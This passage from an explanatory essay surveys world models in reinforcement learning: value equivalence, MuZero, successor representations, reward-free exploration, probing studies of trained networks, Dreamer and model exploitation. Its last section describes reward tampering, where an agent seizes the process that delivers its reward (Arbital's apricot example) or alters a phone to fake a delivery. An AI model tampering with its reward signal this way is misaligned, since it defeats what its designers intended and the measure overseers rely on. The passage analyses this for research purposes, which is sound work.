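Richens and colleagues tested their extraction method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Specifying a policy for an environment of that size takes 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 probabilities that must add up to 1. Writing them all down to two decimal places would take thousands of bits.

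But writing down the policy itself, a table of 20 entries with five options each, also takes 46 bits. Harwood and colleagues prove that no prior could make the policy more informative than this. Under their prior, then, the environment determines the whole table. To reliably arrive at the optimal policy, an agent must get at least 46 bits about the environment from somewhere, such as its own experience or its designer.

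The agent can keep all this information in the policy table, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a separate model. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes. The observer usually cannot work out any single transition probability from the policy, for the same reason as with a myopic agent.

The exact figure depends on the prior. The proof also works for any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, which means that the observer has no advance reason to favour any action. If an observer is already 90% sure that the road is better than the ferry, learning the courier's choice gives 0.47 bits on average instead of 1. The uniform prior also gives zero probability to environments where some transitions are impossible, such as board games and mazes. In the remaining environments, any state can follow any other, so a wrong action anywhere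 lowers the return. A maze, by contrast, may have rooms that a good policy never enters, and the actions it would choose there give no information about the maze.

Harwood and colleagues leave agents that randomise, have memory or are only nearly optimal to future work. A nearly optimal agent might need much less information about the environment, since a mistake in a rarely visited state reduces its expected reward only slightly.

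### Models that only have to get values right

An agent that plans with a model can also do without most of the transition function. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that a planner uses its model to compute Bellman updates. An update takes a policy and a function that gives each state a value, and computes a new value for each state from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

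Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions will get the same results from either model.

Suppose the ferry can land at an east quay or a west quay, or fail to cross. The road is always worth 5.4.

| | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
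| Chance of the east quay | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the west quay | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of failing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ferry's value if both quays pay 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ferry's value if the east quay pays 15 and the west nothing | 6.0 | 1.5 |

If both quays give a reward of 10, the courier loses nothing by using the wrong model, because it would take the road with either model. If only the east quay gives the reward, the courier would take the ferry with the true model but still takes the road with the wrong one, and so receives 0.6 less reward per trip.

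Only the true model gives the ferry the right value for both rewards. The first reward fixes the chance of failing at 0.5 and the second fixes the chance of reaching the east quay at 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for the west quay. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until only the true model is left.

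In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a single value function fixes the average value of the next state for each combination of state and action. These 100 constraints leave 1,800 of the 1,900 parameters free, and it takes 19 sufficiently different value functions to fix them all. If the single function is V∗, the value under the best policy, combining the 100 numbers with the rewards gives the Q∗ table. A model that is value equivalent only for V∗ therefore needs to get right only what a Q-learner also learns. Planning usually requires more, because the planner starts without V∗ and works through a series of rougher estimates, and the model has to give the right update for each.

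The true model is value equivalent for every reward, so an agent that could learn it perfectly would need no other. Grimm and colleagues study agents whose models are too small to be perfect. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, selects the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, regardless of how the agent will use it. They prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent could represent one. They also compared it with training for value equivalence in small tasks, including navigating four rooms and catching a falling object, using data from random actions. Agents that planned with the value-equivalence models earned more reward, especially when the models were very small.

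Farahmand and colleagues proposed a related method, value-aware model learning, in 2017. It penalises a model for its largest error in expected value over a class of value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the model should be "wrong in ways that do not matter" for value. By this standard, a model that learns to reconstruct camera images wastes capacity when the images contain a lot of detail unrelated to the reward.

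*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this penalty to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The wrong model of the ferry moves 0.3 of the probability from the east quay to the west. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their rewards, the Wasserstein distance is 0 when both quays give a reward of 10, and 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 when only the east quay gives a reward. These distances match the errors in the ferry's value in the table. The simulation lemma's measure of error is 0.6 for both rewards.

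### MuZero

The best-known agent of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed at DeepMind. Its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the rules of the game, but MuZero has to learn a model to plan with. The model has three parts:

- The representation function turns the observations so far, such as a Go position, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
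- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and how likely the agent is to choose each action there.

Before each move, MuZero uses its learned model to search through sequences of actions, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. In training, it runs the model for five steps along a recorded game and compares the predictions with the rewards the agent received, the actions its search favoured and an estimate of the return. Training does not require the model's hidden states to match the board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it.

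MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also outscored the best earlier agent, which was model-free, on 42 of 57 Atari games. In a test of how much MuZero's method contributed, a similar network trained on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

This success doesn't show that MuZero's model is accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of 80 MuZero agents trained on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the returns the models predicted for sequences of actions with the actual returns. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost perfect over a step or two, but the errors grew over longer horizons, even within the five or ten steps used in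 training. Errors also tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In two of the tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support a search for better policies. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its prediction function assigns high probability. When the researchers gave all actions equal weight instead, planning with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and the landing task. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than planning with a perfect model. With the original weighting restored, planning improved modestly on the network's own policy in two of the tasks, but not in Breakout.

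They conclude that the guidance both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies. To isolate the model, they replaced MuZero's value estimates with random simulated play, so the experiments understate what the complete agent can do. The experiments also don't cover later versions with extra training targets. But they do show that training a model for value equivalence doesn't guarantee that it will be value equivalent, particularly for policies the agent hasn't tried.

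### Learning from values alone

Chance events cause a further problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that the training objectives used in MuZero and related methods can favour a wrong model if the model makes random predictions. Suppose a ferry gets through on 60% of trips, and a successful trip pays 10. The model draws a random outcome, which is a success with probability q, and training penalises the squared difference between the value of that outcome and the value of what really happened. The two differ with probability

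0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

and each difference costs 10² = 100. The average penalty is lowest at q = 1, so training favours a model in which the ferry never fails. That model values the ferry at 10, when its true value is 6.

The penalty is the squared error in the average value plus the variance of the outcomes. Part of that variance comes from the model's own predictions, and this part shrinks if the model becomes overconfident. Voelcker and colleagues therefore subtract the variance of the model's predictions, which they estimate by drawing several outcomes from the model for each real one. In the example, this subtracts 100q(1 − q) and moves the minimum to the correct q = 0.6.

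MuZero's own dynamics function isn't random, so it avoids this problem. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, if values vary continuously between states, a model without randomness can predict the value of the next state correctly, even in a random environment. For the ferry, it could get the average value right by predicting a hidden state worth 6, which matches no real trip because every trip pays either 10 or nothing.

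The researchers also tested their correction on simulated bodies that learn to move. It clearly helped a humanoid when they used a MuZero-style objective, but made less difference for a dog. To learn the humanoid tasks at all, the agents also had to be trained to predict the next hidden state. Even an agent that ultimately needs only values can learn them much more easily if it also learns to predict other things.

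*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) trains a model only to predict the next observation and uses a separate network to estimate that observation's value. The agent plays games in which it cannot see some objects at first. The model predicts what the agent would observe after each available action, and the agent takes the action whose predicted observation has the highest value. On new data, the predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

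Even so, the agent scored 66.4%, compared with 61.7% for an untrained model. It scored 65.3% when the predictions were replaced with the true next observations but the list of available actions was left out of date, as the model leaves it. The wrong predictions therefore did not visibly harm the agent's choices. This may be partly because 44% of the training data for this test came from actions the agent's policy had not chosen, which is the kind of data MuZero lacks.

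### Separating visits from rewards

A Q-value combines what will happen with what it is worth. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps the two apart but stops short of a full model. Take a fixed policy π and a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, and count the reward of the current state first. Let P be the table of probabilities that π leads from one state to another, which averages the transition function over the actions π takes. The Bellman equation for all states together is then

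V = r + γPV

Moving γPV to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse, M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, is the successor representation. Pᵗ contains the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, so each entry M(s,s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits counting for less. Harwood and colleagues use the same sum in their proof to show that values vary smoothly with the transition probabilities.

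Suppose a courier at home tries each day to cross to the market, succeeds half the time, and always returns home the day after arriving. With γ = 0.9, the first row of M contains the expected discounted visits from home, which are 6.9 to home and 3.1 to the market. If the market pays 10 per visit and home pays nothing, starting from home is worth 31. If the payment rises to 12, the value becomes 3.1 × 12, or about 37. The courier can calculate this without the extra trips the Q-learner needed to learn the effect of such a change.

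However, M predicts visits under only one policy. Suppose the market is now two crossings away, with an island in between, and has never paid anything. The courier's policy is to stay at home and to return there if it is ever on the island. When the market starts paying, M still predicts no visits to it from home or from the island. Sailing to the island therefore looks worthless, because M's predictions are based on a policy of turning back. A planner with the full transition function would find the route immediately.

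For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the options compare as follows:

| What the agent stores | Size | What it gives directly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 20 entries (46 bits) | The best action for one reward |
| Q∗ | 100 numbers | The value of each action for one reward |
| Successor representation of one policy | 380 free parameters | The value of that policy for any reward on states |
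| Transition function | 1,900 free parameters | The best policy for any reward, after planning |

The successor representation M has 20 × 19 = 380 free parameters because it contains the same information as P, which can be recovered by inverting M. P does not include the separate effects of actions the policy never takes. To compare actions without a model, an agent needs a larger version with a row for each state-action pair. A similar calculation recovers the entire transition function from this version. An agent that only multiplies these rows by rewards would still miss the island route, even though the rows contain all the information needed to find it.

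### The cost of preparing for every reward

An agent that doesn't yet know its reward has to explore more. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide learning into two phases. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and has to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best, without exploring further. If S is the number of states and A the number of actions, the number of episodes it needs grows as

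- SA/ε² for one reward known in advance
- S²A/ε² for all possible rewards

These formulas leave out logarithms and factors that depend on the length of an episode. The figure they give for preparing for every reward is about 20 times the figure for preparing for one reward when the environment has 20 states, and about 1,000 times when it has 1,000 states.

The extra factor of S arises because estimating a whole distribution takes more data than estimating one average. Suppose the ferry lands at one of 1,000 places, all equally likely, and each pays between 0 and 10. After 100 trips, the courier's average earnings estimate the value of a trip with a standard error of at most 0.5, however many landing places there are. But at least 900 of the places are still unseen. If a new reward pays 10 at each unseen place and nothing elsewhere, the courier would estimate from past trips that a trip earns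 nothing, when it earns at least 9 on average.

An agent with one reward can therefore choose well even if its estimates of many individual transition probabilities are poor. Jin and colleagues prove that an agent prepared for every reward needs more accurate estimates. They construct an environment in which certain states lead to many others with almost equal probabilities. The best action depends on the small differences between these probabilities, and with enough different rewards every difference matters, so the agent has to learn them all. This holds for any algorithm, whether or not it builds a model.

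Their own algorithm does build a world model. It first defines an artificial reward for reaching each state at each step of an episode, and learns policies that earn these rewards. It then collects data by picking among these policies at random, estimates the transition function from the data, and uses the estimate to plan for whatever reward it is given. The estimates can be inaccurate for states that no policy is likely to reach, because those states can contribute very little to the expected return.

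Most agents with several tasks fall between the two extremes. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for small enough ε, an agent can prepare for a fairly large fixed set of rewards in about as many episodes as it needs for one, even if it doesn't see the rewards while exploring. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) study an agent that knows its M rewards from the start. Learning each one separately would multiply the number of episodes by M. Their algorithm shares one estimate of the transition function among all the rewards and practises more often on those whose values are still uncertain. It multiplies the number of episodes by only about log M, so going from a thousand rewards to a million roughly doubles the number needed.

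They also prove that no algorithm can do much better, because the exploration needed for M rewards and S states must grow at least in proportion to log M or S, whichever is smaller. With 20 states, log M reaches S at around 485 million rewards. Beyond roughly that number, exploring without any reward is just as efficient.

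## What do experiments on trained AI systems show?

A proof applies only to agents that meet its assumptions, so researchers also test trained systems. They ask whether a network forms a world model when nobody has built one into it, and whether an agent earns more reward if it learns an explicit model.

To look for a world model, researchers usually train a probe, a simple function that predicts some fact about the environment from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity that encodes the fact and check whether the network then behaves as if the fact had changed. Showing that the information helps the agent succeed requires a third test, which compares the agent with others that lack the information.

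The best-known early experiment used Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes of the network's internal activations recovered the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers edited this encoded board, the predicted moves changed to match. But the network never received a reward, and a board position describes only the current state.

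### Planning in a model-free Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a model-free agent that plays the game well and solves more levels when given extra computing time. This suggests planning, although a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

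Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such an agent. Its memory has the same layout as the 8×8 grid, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and the agent updates it three times before every move. They trained probes to predict two things about each square from its 32 numbers: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

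Together, the predictions for all squares trace routes from the boxes to the targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes drops a blocked route for a longer one that works. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did.

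To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the pattern for "never" to its memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to its memory of the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

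| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The patterns from the probes worked much more often and more consistently than random patterns, whose results varied widely. The agent therefore uses the plans, which also appeared in training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computing time.

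The agent's predictions cover less than a transition function because they concern only where the agent and the boxes will go under its own plans. The probes did not test whether it can predict the result of an arbitrary move. Its grid-shaped memory also suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they did not establish whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

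### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi trips through Manhattan. Each trip consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest", and the transformers learned to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

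A network trained on shortest taxi routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time. For a network trained on random walks, a probe did so 99% of the time.

However, legal turns are weak evidence that a system has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

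They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same further turns after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk network scored 0.50. If two routes end in different places, some continuations should be legal after one and illegal after the other. The random-walk network recognised almost all of these differences, but the shortest-route network recognised a fifth.

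Detours exposed the same weakness. When the researchers replaced about one in ten of the shortest-route network's turns with a random legal turn, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network handled these detours, but only 51% of its trips were valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. A map reconstructed from its trips contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. The researchers concluded that even this network had not come close to recovering the real map.

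In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least nine times in ten. They then edited this activity so that it encoded a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the turn that led from there to the destination. When they inserted random intersections instead, it did so in 8% of cases.

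The network also encodes which streets connect the intersections. The researchers inserted an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the signal for the correct next intersection. This is information about how actions change the state, so the network has a world model in the broad sense. The network has a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Without that signal, it still makes legal turns but rarely reaches distant destinations.

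The network's mistakes come from misidentifying the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of states in ordinary trips but 5.4% in the test that produced the distorted map.

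When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for accepting the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Even in pairs of routes that had failed this second test, the network's activity correctly indicated the shared intersection at the end of both routes. The earlier tests had therefore measured how reliably the network navigates, which depends on more than its internal map.

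The networks trained on efficient routes do not have such a map. In the shortest-route network, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. A network can predict efficient routes without learning much about what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks include many wrong turns. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on artificially generated games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did poorly.

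### Planets without gravity

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, which explains the orbits.

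Their test depends on how a network generalises from a few examples. The gravitational force between a planet and its sun depends only on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

A network that already represents masses and distances should need few examples to learn this force. The researchers trained theirs on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. Three of them did not include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

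Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones, so the network had learned as much about the board as predicting moves required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and it could not have calculated the force without accurate distances.

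Giving the network ordinary coordinates removed that problem, but small errors then accumulated when the network predicted from its own predictions, so simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding moderate noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors, after which it predicted better than the best version with bins.

Even so, a network given up to 100 past positions did not rely on Newton's account of the motion. Probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's current position and velocity, which are all Newton's laws require, but too few to fit an ellipse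 directly.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because a long record averages out noise. We therefore can't tell from good predictions which model a network has learned, and the most accurate network may not be the one whose model a physicist would prefer. An ellipse is also a world model in the broad sense, since it predicts where the planet will go next. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind would keep working in situations very different from the training data. They probed the networks but didn't intervene on them, so their evidence shows what information the networks contain, not how they use it. The data also contained no actions, so neither study tests whether a network can predict the effects of its own actions.

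### Can language models predict the results of their actions?

Language models learn from text that describes many actions and their consequences. Zhu points out that predicting the next word in such text can teach a network how the world responds to actions, although nobody designed the task for that purpose.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, measured how well language models predict software's responses to an AI agent's actions. The benchmark contains 2,170 steps from real sessions in which agents used command lines, search engines, phones and other software. A model is given the session so far and the agent's next action, and has to write what the software will return. Another language model compares the prediction with the real response and grades it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

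On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3, Claude Opus 4.6 57.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6. The Qwen Team's own model scored 54.7 before the team trained it to predict such responses and 58.7 afterwards. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The scores are grades, not percentages of correct predictions, but they show that leading models in the first half of 2026 could only partly predict the results of agents' actions.

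Some kinds of software are much harder to predict than others. The best score was 68.5 for programming tools and 37.8 for web search. A model can often infer what a command will do, but predicting search results requires knowledge of what is on the web. Training on one kind of software also improved predictions for others. For example, a smaller model's web search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0 after it was trained to predict only command-line output.

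### Training inside a learned model

The Dreamer agents are the best-known test of whether an explicit model earns more reward. They learn a latent model, which predicts compressed descriptions of observations. Oh divides such a model into four parts:

- The encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called the latent state.
- The recurrent state carries information from earlier steps, so the model can keep track of things the agent no longer sees.
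- The dynamics model predicts a probability for each possible next latent state.
- The decoder turns latent states back into observations, so that training can compare them with the real ones.

Dreamer, an agent developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, repeats a cycle. It acts in the environment, records what happens, and uses these records to train its world model, which includes a part that predicts reward. Then, starting from latent states in its recorded experience, it uses the model to simulate about 15 steps ahead and adjusts its policy towards actions with a higher predicted return. A learned value estimate accounts for rewards beyond those steps. When Dreamer acts, it follows its policy without searching, whereas MuZero searches with its model before every move.

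DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Its most famous result is in the video game Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires a long sequence of actions, such as collecting wood, making tools and mining iron. All the DreamerV3 agents they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any examples of human play. The model-free agents in the comparison found none. The researchers made the game slightly easier than usual by making blocks break faster.

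Dreamer 4, also from 2025, never acted in Minecraft during training. It learned a model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model. When tested in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. It outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from roughly 100 times as much data. The two Dreamer experiments tested different things, since DreamerV3 had to discover everything by trial and error, while Dreamer 4 had human play to learn from but could not correct its model by acting in the game.

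### Comparisons with model-free agents

Model-free agents have also improved. MR.Q, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2025, likewise uses one set of settings for many kinds of task. It earned more reward than DreamerV3 on simulated robots, but DreamerV3, which has a much larger network, did better on Atari games. Bush and colleagues note that the model-free DRC agent outperforms MuZero in Sokoban.

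MR.Q trains its encoder to predict the next latent state and the reward, then learns action values from the encoded observations and never simulates a future. Similarly, when Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3's training, they found that its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on learning from rewards and values. Part of the benefit of learning a model therefore seems to come from better descriptions of the current situation, which a model-free agent can use too.

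Comparing whole agents doesn't show how much the world model contributes, because the agents also differ in network size, exploration and many other details. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with language-model agents in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They used the training method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which has an agent predict what the environment will return after an action and rewards it if the prediction is close, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better actions.

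The researchers trained copies of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways. The first copy had to predict the true next observation. The second had to predict a real observation taken from another step, which usually didn't match the true next one. The third was rewarded at random, as if by coin toss. They tested the copies in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. In this test, the agent could choose from a list of permitted actions.

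| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true observations raised the share of tasks the agent solved in one attempt by 26 percentage points. Training on wrong observations made the agent's predictions much worse but still produced about nine tenths of that gain, and training with random rewards produced nearly three quarters. Without the list of permitted actions, the agent trained on true observations solved 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, while the agents trained on wrong observations and with random rewards each solved more than 14%.

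All three kinds of training made the agents compare alternative actions and revise their decisions more often, and spend less time repeating the same steps. In the test with the list, the untrained agent spent 25% of its steps in such loops, and the trained agents spent between 2% and 3%. These changes in reasoning probably explain much of the improvement, and none of them requires correct information about the environment.

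Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards also improved Qwen2.5 models at mathematics but did little for several other families of models, so the result may partly reflect a peculiarity of Qwen2.5. True observations still produced the highest single-attempt success rate when the agent had the list, so Che and colleagues don't show that accurate prediction is useless.

The Qwen Team found that a model became a better agent after it was trained to predict how software responds, gaining 11.3 points on one benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The gain could come from knowledge of the software, practice in reasoning, or both. Comparing the model with one trained on incorrect responses would help to separate these explanations. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) reports that agents improve more when their training targets come from their own statements about what they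 understand and what they are unsure of. It concludes that researchers should judge such targets by the decisions they lead to, because accurate predictions and good decisions are different goals.

An agent may also fail to use a good world model it already has. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that process text and images on tasks such as Sokoban and robot control. The models could try out actions in an exact simulator of the environment before taking them. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most did worse on average when they had it. The models often chose unhelpful simulations, misread the results or didn't act on them. The study shows that an accurate world model helps only if the agent knows when to consult it and how to use the results. The models tested date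 from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may be better at this.

### When a planner exploits its model

An agent that searches for the best action in an imperfect model tends to find actions that look good only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose a courier compares ten routes that are all worth 5, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average, but the courier will earn only 5. With 1,000 routes, the highest estimate will be about 8.2. A more thorough search therefore makes the courier's expectations less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed.

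The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the harm a model's errors can do. Exploitation makes bad cases more likely than they would be by chance, because the search favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. They could adjust how random the model's predictions were. With very little randomness, the agent exploited an error in the model by moving in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. With more randomness, the agent could no longer rely on the model's exact errors, and its average fell to 918 steps in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

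Several other methods reduce the problem. The most direct is to keep acting in the real environment, as DreamerV3 does. If the policy depends on an error in the model, the agent will soon observe the real result, and the next round of training can correct it. Dreamer 4 could not do this because it learned only from recordings.

Another method is to imagine only a few steps ahead from situations the agent has actually encountered, so errors have less time to build up. Zidan and colleagues still list accumulating prediction errors among the field's main unsolved problems. Liu and colleagues made their orbit model more stable over many steps by adding noise in training, but a stable model can still be wrong about actions missing from its data.

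For agents that learn only from recordings, researchers often train several models on the same data. The models' predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little, so the agent can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever they differ. MuZero has some of the same protection against model errors because its search favours actions to which its policy already assigns a high probability. Both methods keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, so it may miss a better option that it has never tried.

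An agent can score highly inside a world model because its policy has improved or because it exploits an error in the model, so it has to be tested in the real environment. The Qwen Team ran such a test on agents trained inside its language-model simulator. When the simulator had too little information about the software it imitated, training lowered the agent's score on a test with real software tools from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator had detailed instructions about the software's hidden state and which difficulties to introduce, the score rose to 36.1.

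The team also trained an agent to search the web inside fictional worlds, with invented facts and search results. On real searches, this agent scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for one trained with a live search engine and 34.0 before either kind of training. The simulated search results omitted full answers by design, so the agent learned to open pages and read them. The agent trained on the live web learned to open fewer pages, because the short summaries in real search results often contained enough. The simulator was useful despite its false facts because the search habits the agent learned also worked on the real web.

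## What happens when the reward is itself something the agent predicts?

An agent that exploits an error in its model earns less reward than it predicted, but an agent can also fail when its model is accurate. Reward reaches an agent through some physical process, such as a sensor, a wire or a person pressing a button, and a good enough model will predict what happens if the agent interferes with that process. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent whose designers reward it for putting an apricot on a plate. They intend a real apricot to be the only effective way to earn the reward, but a capable agent might instead take control of the process that delivers it. The agent would then receive the reward it predicted without putting an apricot on the plate.

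### Signals, histories and model states

Whether an agent would do this depends on what it maximises. Let h be a history of actions and percepts, and P(h|π) the agent's probability for that history if it follows policy π. An agent that maximises a received signal, as AIXI does, chooses the policy with the largest value of

Σₕ P(h|π) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

A utility over histories replaces the sum of rewards with any function u of what the agent has done and observed:

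Σₕ P(h|π) × u(h)

A utility over model states depends on what the agent infers about the world. If q is its learned model and z is a sequence of states in that model, the agent maximises

Σₕ P(h|π) × Σ_z P(z|h,q) × u(z)

The inner sum assigns each history a single number, so this is formally a utility function over histories too. But that number depends on what the history, including the agent's own actions, implies about the world.

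Suppose a courier's phone shows whether a parcel has reached the depot, and the courier receives a reward of 6 whenever the phone displays "delivered". The courier can take the parcel by road, which succeeds nine times in ten, or stay at home and alter the phone so that it always displays "delivered".

| What the courier maximises | Take the road | Alter the phone |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it receives | 5.4 | 6 |
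| A utility over histories that looks only at the phone's messages | 5.4 | 6 |
| A utility of 6 for a parcel at the depot, according to its model | 5.4 | 0 |

A utility over histories could also give the right answer if it assigned 0 to every history in which the courier altered the phone, but its designer would have to think of every such trick in advance.

### The delusion box

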